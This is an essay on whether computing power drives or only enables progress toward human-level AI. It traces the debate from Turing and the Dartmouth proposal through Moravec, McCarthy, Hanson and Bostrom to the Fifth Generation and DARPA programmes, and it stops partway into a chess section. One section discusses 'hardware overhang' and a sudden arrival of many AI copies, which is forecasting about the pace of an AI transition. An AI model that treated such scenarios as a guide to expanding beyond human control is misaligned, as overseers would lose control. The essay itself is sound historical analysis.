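# Does computing power drive progress toward strong AI, or only enable it?

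## The question, and the founders' answer that programs were the obstacle

Strong AI is artificial intelligence with the general abilities of a human being, unlike a program that can only play chess or read handwriting. The term refers here to capability, although the philosopher John Searle used it for the separate claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about what they need to build strong AI. Some have held that they need much faster and larger computers, while others have held that they need new ideas, which better computers only make easier to try.

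Compute is the computing power that a piece of research or a system uses or has available. Researchers today usually count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Training runs are the computations in which developers fit a model to its data. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international review. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. Writers of the 1950s instead discussed speed and storage, both of which count as compute, and measured storage in binary digits (bits).

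Everyone in the dispute agrees that AI research needs compute, but they disagree about what adding more of it does. Compute is an *enabling input* if research needs it but adding more of it alone produces no new abilities, and a *driver* if adding more produces new abilities while the ideas stay much the same. The *binding constraint* at a given time is the input that would speed progress most if it alone increased, and it can change from one decade to the next.

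An input can be necessary without being scarce. Suppose each experiment takes one programmer a month and uses ten hours of machine time. A laboratory with two programmers and a hundred machine-hours a month completes two experiments a month and leaves eighty hours unused. Doubling the machine-hours would not change its output, but doubling the programmers would raise it to four experiments. The machine is still necessary, because without it the laboratory would complete none. If the laboratory grew to twenty programmers, a hundred machine-hours would cover only ten experiments, half the programmers would have nothing to run, and any extra money should go to machine time.

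The same reasoning gives a test for any period in the history of AI. If P(C, I) is the progress that compute C and ideas I yield together, the test compares P(kC, I), where compute is multiplied by some factor k and ideas stay fixed, with P(C, kI), where ideas are multiplied by k and compute stays fixed. Ideas have no natural unit, so in practice one has to substitute something measurable, such as the number of researchers or the compute that a better method saves. Neither input has ever stayed fixed for long. Real inputs can also partly replace each other, unlike those in the invented laboratory. For example, a fast machine lets a programmer use a crude method. The test is still useful because people arguing about compute have often shown that it is necessary and concluded that it is scarce, or shown that it is insufficient and concluded that it hardly matters.

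### Turing's estimates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* traces the AI research programme to Turing's claim that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain. Turing (1950) defended the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

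Turing could set most questions about hardware aside because of a property he called universality. A digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, provided it has enough storage, enough speed and the right program. Researchers therefore needed no new kind of machine. Even Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century and never completed, was equal in this sense to the electronic computer at Manchester, though Turing estimated it would have run about a hundred times slower. The remaining questions were how much storage, how much speed and what program were needed, and he took a view on each.

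His storage figures, set against the Manchester machine of 1950, were these:

| Store | Binary digits | Multiple of the Manchester machine |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer | 165,000 | 1 |
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 | 60 |
| Enough for the imitation game | 10^9 | 6,000 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 | 12,000 |
| Human brain, range of estimates | 10^10 to 10^15 | 60,000 to 6 billion |

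Turing inclined toward the lower estimates of the brain's storage capacity and supposed that most of it went to retaining visual impressions. He therefore thought 10^9 would be enough, at least for playing the imitation game against a blind man. Existing machines fell short of that by a factor of about 6,000, and the largest store engineers could then have built fell short by a factor of 100. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, a secondary account, Turing compared the memory of the computer he was designing in 1947 with that of a minnow. He also thought ability depended partly on storage, and wrote that the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour is just a way of saying that they cannot have much storage capacity. But he expected engineers to supply the missing storage in the ordinary course of their work, and concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

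Turing was even less concerned about speed. He thought the machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which left a margin for losses elsewhere. This argument is weak because it compares single parts, and a brain has vastly more nerve cells working at once than any computer of 1950 had components. If the brain has a million times as many parts, a machine whose parts are each a thousand times faster still has less total computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later took the opposite view of how much raw power mattered.

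Turing then estimated the labour. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, he wrote, so about sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job if they threw nothing away. The multiplication is easy to check:

- 1,000 digits × 60 workers = 60,000 digits a day
- 60,000 × 365 days = 21.9 million digits a year
- 21.9 million × 50 years = about 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Sixty workers writing for fifty years would produce about enough digits to fill the store. (With 250 working days a year, the total is 750 million. If Turing was counting decimal digits, it is about 3.6 × 10^9 binary ones. The order of magnitude is the same either way.) Turing was therefore estimating the labour needed to fill a machine's whole memory by hand, and he presumably arrived at sixty workers by dividing the size of the store by what one person could write in fifty years.

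On these assumptions, six hundred workers with a store of 10^9 digits would finish in five years, while a store ten times as large would not help sixty workers finish any sooner. Once the store holds 10^9 digits, programming labour is the binding constraint.

The trouble is that the sum counts writing and not ideas. It assumes sixty people who already know what to put down, and Turing did not believe that anyone knew. He was franker about this on the radio. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, describes the series of talks by British computing pioneers to which Turing contributed on 15 May 1951. In his talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing granted that present computers probably lacked the storage to imitate a brain, though they might well have the speed. One would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester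 computer, or else a better technique for storing information. (A hundred times 165,000 is only 1.65 × 10^7, far below his 10^9 of the year before. A newer machine had replaced the one of 1950, and "at least" covers a good deal, but he evidently held these numbers loosely.)

Turing explained the relation between storage and programs by imagining two men who want to write their autobiographies. The man with the more eventful life needs more paper and also has to think harder about what to say. Getting enough paper is at worst a technical or financial problem. Knowing what to say is a more fundamental problem, and it gets worse if the writer knows nothing about the subject, such as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about Martian family life while on a desert island, where there was not enough paper and nobody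 would have known what to write even if there had been.

This is about as clear a description of an enabling input as the early literature offers, and it is more careful than the slogan about programming. In 1951 both paper and knowledge were in short supply, and more of either alone would not have produced a thinking machine. Turing thought the knowledge would be harder to obtain, because money and engineering would supply the paper, while no comparable procedure existed for supplying the knowledge.

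Turing was right about storage. By 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary personal computer held many times 10^9 binary digits, but no program played the imitation game at the level he had forecast. This shows that storage of that size was insufficient with the ideas people had by then. It doesn't prove that programs were the obstacle, because Turing may have set the requirement for storage or speed too low, in which case programmers had been working on machines far too small for the job.

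### The Dartmouth proposal

Four American researchers reached a similar judgement in the document that gave the field its name. In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956. It listed seven aspects of the problem, starting with computers. The researchers conceded that the computers of the time might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of existing machines.

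This is a stronger claim than Turing's. He thought the hardware would be adequate by the time anyone had the program. McCarthy and his co-authors thought researchers were not making full use of the hardware of 1955, and that better programs would bring progress at once on the same machines. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, was in a good position to judge, because he had been jointly responsible for designing the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. None of the other six items on the list concerned building a faster machine. They were language, networks of artificial neurons, the theory of how large a calculation must be, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought.

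The item on the size of calculations covers the obvious way compute might have driven progress. McCarthy and colleagues observed that if a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. This method needs almost no insight, and a faster machine finishes sooner. They dismissed it as inefficient and asked for a theory that would measure efficiency and so rule it out. Similarly, they thought randomness would be efficient only if intuition guided it. They did not estimate how much faster computers would have to become before undirected search became practical.

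### Why the view was reasonable

Neither document contains an experiment. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and the Dartmouth proposal gives its judgement in one sentence. Even so, it was sensible to believe that programs were the obstacle, given how programming worked then. Turing explained that to make a machine copy a person at some complex task, one has to ask the person how he does it and translate the answer into a table of instructions. A machine programmed this way can do what people can explain. Running the table a thousand times faster produces the same behaviour in a thousandth of the time. This helps with an astronomer's calculations, but not with programming a machine to understand sentences when people cannot say how they understand them.

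The other speakers in the BBC series described programming similarly. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, insisted that the programmer had to think out every instruction in detail, including those by which a program modified itself. Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician, said the power of computers came from repeating instructions. If a job of 100,000 operations needed 100,000 instructions, he said, somebody would have to punch them all and might as well do the sums with pencil and paper. Speed becomes useful once a person has found a short set of instructions worth repeating. Mathematicians had many such sets for equations, but nobody had one for holding a conversation.

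Compute was scarce. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the Cambridge computer, said in his talk that one could count the world's working electronic machines on the fingers of one hand. But the machines were needed for calculations that people already knew how to specify. Jones quotes Wilkes's list: the orbits of minor planets, the equilibrium of gaseous stars, and the behaviour of radio waves in the upper atmosphere. Ten more machines would have allowed more of these calculations, but would not have shown anyone how to program a game of bridge, which Wilkes noted no one had yet done.

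The founders' conclusion depended on the premise that a person must first work out and write down whatever a machine could do. Turing himself wanted to escape from that premise. After estimating that the programming would take sixty workers fifty years, he remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed to write a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and then to teach it, finding a good design by a process he compared with evolution. Such a machine would acquire most of its 10^9 digits by learning, so it would have to do work that programmers no longer did. The argument that computers did not need to be faster therefore depends on how much computation this would take, which Turing did not estimate. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

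## Moravec's case for raw power and McCarthy's reply, 1976 to 2010

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, estimated how much computing a whole brain does, whereas Turing had compared only the speed of single parts. He concluded that his colleagues' machines were about a million times too weak for intelligence. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory and had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, replied within three weeks.

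### A million times too weak

Moravec started from vision, because physiologists understood the first layers of the visual system fairly well. Neurons there apply simple operations to the whole image, such as picking out edges or motion, and programmers had written similar operations for the PDP-10, the computer on which most AI researchers then worked. He compared the two in five steps:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated each image as a picture of a million points, or pixels.
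2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation. Each image therefore passes through about a thousand operations.
3. The eye takes in ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.
4. A tightly hand-coded PDP-10 program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about sixteen times as many, so it would need 160 seconds.
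5. Since 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million, the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow.

He then lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten, his guess at how much a general-purpose computer would gain by skipping operations that a particular part of the picture does not need. Matching the visual system would then take "a mere 100,000" PDP-10s.

The second step is the shakiest because it assumes that the visual cortex does as much computing for its thickness as the layers near the retina, which physiologists had studied in the most detail. The size of the gap also depends on how the programmer works. Moravec estimated that the same calculation would take 10 to 100 times as many machines in interpreted Lisp, the language many AI researchers preferred, and far fewer if the computer's parts were rewired for the task. Efficient programs take longer to write, so a faster machine saves programmers' time.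 Moravec was therefore partly measuring how much programming time people were willing to spend.

Moravec checked the result with a second estimate, this time for the whole brain. He measured computing power by how unpredictably a system changes state. If a system can move to state *i* with probability *pᵢ* in time *tᵢ*, its power is the sum of −*pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* / *tᵢ*, in bits per second. A PDP-10 had a power of at most about 10^7. A brain of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, came to 4 × 10^13, and Moravec called the ratio about a million. This roughly agrees with the first estimate, but the measure is poor because a source of random electrical noise would score highly on it without computing anything.

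Moravec thought that engineers would soon close the gap. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and he expected the microprocessor boom to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and another tenfold in the five after that. In 1976, the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000. He predicted that by 1986 $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines.

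### Flight and brute force

Moravec relied on an analogy with flight to argue that a machine a million times faster would be intelligent, since the arithmetic alone does not show this. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Similarly, mammals, birds and octopuses had evolved capable brains separately, which suggested to him that intelligence was not so hard to construct. Designing an aircraft is very difficult when engines are weak for their weight, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers learned aerodynamics most quickly once they had bad aeroplanes to experiment with, and Moravec expected AI researchers to learn from bad, wasteful programs.

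Moravec's analogy of the flying shingle gives no reason to think that a bigger engine would also steer it. But he also made two claims about AI itself. The first was that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which were impractical only because machines were too slow. As a result, he said, researchers looked for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. The second was that more computing power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements.

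These claims need different evidence. If brute-force solutions are already known, compute drives progress, and adding more of it to the ideas of 1976 would produce new abilities at once. If compute instead lets people try more schemes, they still have to think of the schemes and recognise a good one, and compute helps by getting them to better ideas sooner.

### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a short list of objections in a file dated 29 May. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include"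 Moravec's millionfold increase.

The three statements are consistent, although that concession looks like a retreat. Running a program can take much less compute than finding it. Perhaps a sufficiently clever programmer could fit a mind into a PDP-10, but real programmers would first have to build an inefficient version on a far larger computer and then learn how to shrink it. Anyone who believes this can deny that AI requires fast computers and still want them for research. McCarthy allowed that compute might be the binding constraint on research and denied only that it would be enough.

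McCarthy gave no argument for his first two statements. Nobody had a program that came near human-level intelligence on a PDP-10, or any proof that one could exist. His statement that a billionfold increase in computing power offered "no guarantee" is easy to defend, since Moravec could not guarantee success.

McCarthy's reply to the claim about brute force was much better. He called it "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to show why. A slow computer with enough time and storage can do whatever a fast one can, as Turing's universality implies. Processing one complete picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, which is 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy expected the newer KL-10 to take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could therefore run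 it over a weekend and show people the result.

McCarthy was right about the claim he actually made, which concerned known solutions. Moravec could describe the simple operations near the retina, but nobody could say what the other several hundred operations should be. Storage would have been a lesser problem. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10's memory held 9.4 million bits, and a million-pixel picture at eight bits per pixel would have nearly filled it, but using a smaller picture or a disk would have solved that.

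The objection has much less force against the claim about experiments. Suppose that finding a working vision program takes 1,000 attempts, and that testing each attempt fairly takes 100 pictures. At 160,000 seconds a picture, the search would take 1.6 × 10^10 seconds, or about 500 years. A machine a million times faster would finish in under five hours. The numbers of attempts and pictures are invented, but any search of this kind multiplies the time for a single run by the number of runs, so a tolerable wait of two days for one picture becomes an impossible wait for a working method. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later made the same distinction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He conceded that weak hardware might in principle run a human-level mind very slowly, but he thought it much more likely that devising the software would take many false starts.

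Faster trials also have a limit, as McCarthy's remark about a billionfold increase shows. If none of the schemes people think of trying would work, testing them all in an afternoon only reveals their failure sooner. A quick failure may suggest a better scheme, as Moravec hoped, but in 1976 neither man had any evidence of how often this happens in practice.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 version of the essay, Moravec still complained that AI research centred on computers less powerful than necessary. He narrowed the dispute in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*. The belief that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, he wrote, but it was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This is a good argument about robots, which have to process sensory data as it arrives, but it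 doesn't answer McCarthy's point about a single picture, which a computer can take as long as it needs to process.

McCarthy did not change his view either. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also argued that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He was thinking mainly of chess programs, which by then beat grandmasters by examining enormous numbers of positions.

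McCarthy's rule assumes that an efficient mechanism exists. For some tasks one surely does, but on Moravec's figures a person recognising a face also uses a great deal of computation, and a program that used as much would be no more wasteful than the brain. By McCarthy's rule, the program's designers would have failed to understand the task, even though there was no more efficient mechanism to find. Even where the rule is right, it concerns what designers understand, not what their machines can do. Someone could still build a capable program by brute force and work out afterwards how it could have been smaller.

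### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec added a historical argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He claimed that AI researchers had never really tested the effect of faster computers, because for thirty years they had not had any. Between 1960 and 1990, the power of computers in general grew about a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

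The reason was money. Computing became cheaper, but the budget behind each AI machine shrank as fast as the price, and researchers took the gain as more machines instead of stronger ones. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his 1998 book, Moravec gave approximate prices:

| Period | Price of a typical AI machine | Power for one program |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
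| 1970s | $1,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

Once computer prices could fall no further, computing power began to rise, and in Moravec's account, results followed. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across country in the 1990s. Programs for reading printed text became good at about 10 MIPS, using hand-designed features, and at about 100 MIPS they began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

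If Moravec's account is right, it comes close to a test that holds compute still while ideas grow. For three decades researchers accumulated ideas while the compute behind each program hardly changed, and progress was slow. Progress sped up when compute began to grow quickly. One of his examples also bears on McCarthy's slow demonstration. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS. The proof was therefore within reach of the machines of 1976, as McCarthy could have pointed out, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory giving up its computer for five years to a program that might find nothing.

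The stall also counts against Moravec's 1976 forecast. He said then that the parts for a machine slightly weaker than 1 MIPS cost roughly $1,000, and he expected the price to fall a thousandfold within ten years. By his later figures, 1 MIPS still cost about $1,000 in 1990. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him because the 1976 figure was for bare components bought in bulk. Human equivalence for a million dollars did not arrive in 1986 as he had forecast, and by 1998 he had raised his estimate of the computing power it required about a hundredfold.

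The economist Robin Hanson (1998) found the history suggestive but incomplete. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best machine available to anyone, Moravec had to show that the best machine had not improved either. Hanson added that Moravec had drawn his examples from fields such as vision and speech, which many researchers avoided because they thought these needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were held back by a lack of knowledge, and success in vision did not prove them wrong.

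Moravec answered the question about dismissals with a simple model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same amount. The model assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, and that the price of computing halves every year. Since a million is about 2^20, each researcher's computer is powerful enough in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and divides the whole computer budget among them, each has a hundred times as much computing power and reaches the threshold in about year 14.

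The hardware would arrive six years sooner, but Moravec did not think ten people could make the necessary discoveries in time. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still called compute "the pacing factor" for AI, but agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers an enormous machine overnight. This concession makes people a second scarce input, so the value of extra compute depends on how many people there are to use it. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and machines. He added that if a larger workforce were no less efficient than a small one, it would be best to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

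Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, objected that speed was only one necessary condition and that the structure of the program was another. Moravec asked him whether a mouse, with a thousandth of a human brain, could achieve human intelligence. Presumably it could not, which supports the view that 1 MIPS computers were hopelessly small, but not the view that size is enough. Moravec's own 1976 essay mentioned elephants and killer whales with brains several times larger than a person's.

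### Would the software follow?

The 1998 forecast rested on a new estimate of the brain's computing power, which Moravec's online excerpt from the book also sets out. The retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

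Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in the peer commentary that the retina is unusually flat and regular, and so a doubtful guide to the rest of the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume lowers the requirement by a factor of 10 to 100. (Sandberg wrote that it would rise, apparently by a slip.) He also counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and arrived at 10^16 a second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted signals at individual synapses. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the answer to 10^17. In a 2005 postscript he added a figure for simulating every neuron in close detail.

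| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Visual system, as 100,000 PDP-10s of about 1 MIPS | 10^11 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals at synapses | 10^17 |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Detailed simulation of every neuron | 2 × 10^19 |

The comparison is rough because the operations differ in kind. Still, a thousandfold disagreement shifts the forecast by only fifteen years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. Bostrom therefore expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

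Bostrom thought that earlier AI research could not have succeeded, because the hardware was "simply not powerful enough". He looked to neuroscience for the software, and made what he called a wild guess that researchers would know the brain's basic principles by about 2012. In later postscripts, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superhuman AI by 2033 below one half.

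Blue Gene/L is weak evidence against Moravec, who had said that nobody would use a scarce supercomputer to imitate a person when people were so plentiful, so AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap. A machine that AI researchers don't use can't speed up their work, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten years between the first such supercomputer and one in an AI laboratory. But the episode shows how much the forecast depended on a second step, getting from the hardware to the program.

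Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Sandberg examined that step. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning they found in Moravec, Vinge and others:

1. Within several decades, processing power greater than the brain's will be inexpensive.
2. If human-level processing power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
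3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

Critics usually attack the second premise. Moravec defended it by arguing that evolution had found intelligence by small steps of trial and error, so engineers could too. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, Sandberg (2010) reported mixed evidence. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

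Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI might depend on a series of rare insights, each possible only after the one before. In that case, ten thousand people working for one year would achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years. But the billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems if Moravec was right that almost none of the growth in computing power before 1990 reached AI programs.

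They were mainly interested in what would follow if software was the limit. If hardware is the limit, the earliest human-level AI will run on the largest computer its builders can afford, with little left over for a second copy, and its further growth will depend on the supply of new machines. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving past the level an AI needs, and there will be computers to spare when somebody writes the program. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". If the program arrives *d* years after the hardware for one copy became affordable, and computing power doubles every *T* years, the same money will run 2^(*d*/*T*) copies. A delay of fifteen years with a doubling time of eighteen months gives about a thousand copies. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, made the same inference and reported that most AI researchers of the time suspected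 software was the bottleneck.

So people who doubt that the software will come soon should expect a late but sudden transition, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual. The reasoning is sound if building an AI takes about as much computing as running it. Moravec had already given a reason to doubt this assumption in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then to copy the results. A laboratory that needs a thousand times as much computing power to train a system as to run it can run a thousand copies as soon as training ends, even if hardware was the limit all along.

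### The forecast for the 2020s

In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He expected machines to take much longer to match people at everything, roughly another half-century. Katja Grace (2015), who studied the record of such forecasts, noted that by 2009 he had lengthened his estimate for closing the gap to another 20 to 30 years.

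The original date for the hardware now looks fairly accurate. A top consumer graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, can do about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. It reaches that speed only on highly repetitive arithmetic, and an ordinary processor is far slower. Moravec drew the same distinction when he rated the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. But neural networks consist largely of repetitive arithmetic, so this limitation weakens his case less than it might have.

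Programs that converse, translate and write software also arrived at about the time Moravec expected the hardware to become cheap, which is the best evidence so far for the second premise of the hardware argument. But people experimenting at home on brain-sized machines did not create them. Such a machine, running at 10^14 operations a second, would need more than 30,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Moravec's factory computer, a thousand times faster, would still need about 32 years. He was roughly right about when the hardware for one brain would become cheap, but he greatly underestimated how much more computing it would take to train the programs.

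## Computers built for AI, and chess won by search, 1977 to 1997

Moravec estimated that AI programs typically had about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990, but some had far more. In the 1980s the Japanese and American governments funded fast parallel computers, which use many processors at once, to run AI. Meanwhile a few engineers built machines that only played chess. In both cases computing power rose sharply while the ideas changed much less. The government projects produced little of the AI their sponsors wanted, but the chess machines eventually beat the world champion.

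### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992. It invested ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). ICOT, the research institute in charge, expected future computers to spend most of their time drawing conclusions from stored knowledge. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes a plan to combine parallel machines with logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list the grandparents. The planners hoped for 100 million to 1 billion of these inferences a second, when an ordinary workstation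 performed about 100,000.

By 1992 ICOT had built several such machines, with about 1,000 processors in all, and an operating system to run them. The German AI researcher Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism and the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software. Evan Tick (1992), an American who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers admired the vision but thought the main failure was that the hardware could not compete commercially. ICOT had tried to overtake ordinary microprocessors, which kept getting faster every year. Tick thought the less visible benefit was a generation of well-trained computer scientists.

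The project is a poor test of how computing power affects AI, because ICOT put most of its effort into programming languages and machines and did little research on AI itself. Even a computer that draws 100 million inferences a second needs people to supply the facts and rules.

### Strategic Computing and the Connection Machine

The American programme tried to supply the AI as well. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the Japanese project to win extra money from Congress, and spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. DARPA wanted a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles. All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human specialists.

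*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the programme, gives DARPA's targets. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA planned for about 15 times as many rules (30,000), applied at least 120 times as fast (12,000 a second), on a computer reaching 10^9 FLOP/s by 1992.

Engineers delivered the speed, but the expert systems did not grow to match it, partly because their rules took so long to write. MYCIN, a system that diagnosed blood infections, had taken twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Faster processors would apply the rules sooner but would not reduce the time people needed to write them. DARPA had hoped to streamline the writing with a general-purpose system for every application, but by 1987 the manager in charge was about to cancel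 the contracts for it.

More rules might not have been enough anyway. McCarthy noted that MYCIN did better than practising doctors within its limits but had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or recovery. The specialists who supplied its rules knew about all of these, and its users had to fill the gaps with their own common sense.

The self-driving vehicle's cameras lost the road when the sun was low, when trees cast shadows, or when trucks had tracked dirt onto the tarmac. The vision programs needed so much computation that the vehicle could process only small, crude images in real time. More compute would have helped with this, but not with the obstacle-avoidance program, which worked only on roads and which the engineers could not even test in a car park.

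The Connection Machine was the programme's most unusual computer. Danny Hillis designed it at MIT to hold a large network of concepts and search all of them at once. The full version had 65,536 simple processors, each handling one bit at a time. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, sold it mostly to scientists for simulations in physics and other fields. A later model, the CM-5, led the first ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers in June 1993 at about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The company went bankrupt the next year. It had helped show that parallel computing worked, but its computers had not led to machine intelligence.

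Compute was only ancillary for expert systems. Computers later exceeded DARPA's target by factors of a thousand and then a million, but *ARPA and SCI* observes that this gave nobody a better expert system. Multiplying compute while the ideas stayed fixed brought almost no improvement.

That result holds only for the ideas that the programme tested. DARPA's planned computer was 100,000 times slower than Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, and the CM-5 was more than 1,000 times slower, so the programme could not have shown that computers as fast as the brain would be useless to people with other methods. *ARPA and SCI* concludes that AI lacked both the computing power and any method that could have used it. Speech recognition was a partial exception. The programme supported statistical models that estimated how likely one sound or word was to follow another, and these led to the first speech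 recognisers of any practical use. The models' probabilities came from data, so nobody had to interview specialists and write down what they knew.

### How a chess program looks ahead

Chess programmers did have a method that could use more compute. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, traces it to a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on, to a fixed depth measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. An evaluation function then scores each final position, mainly by counting the pieces on each side. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

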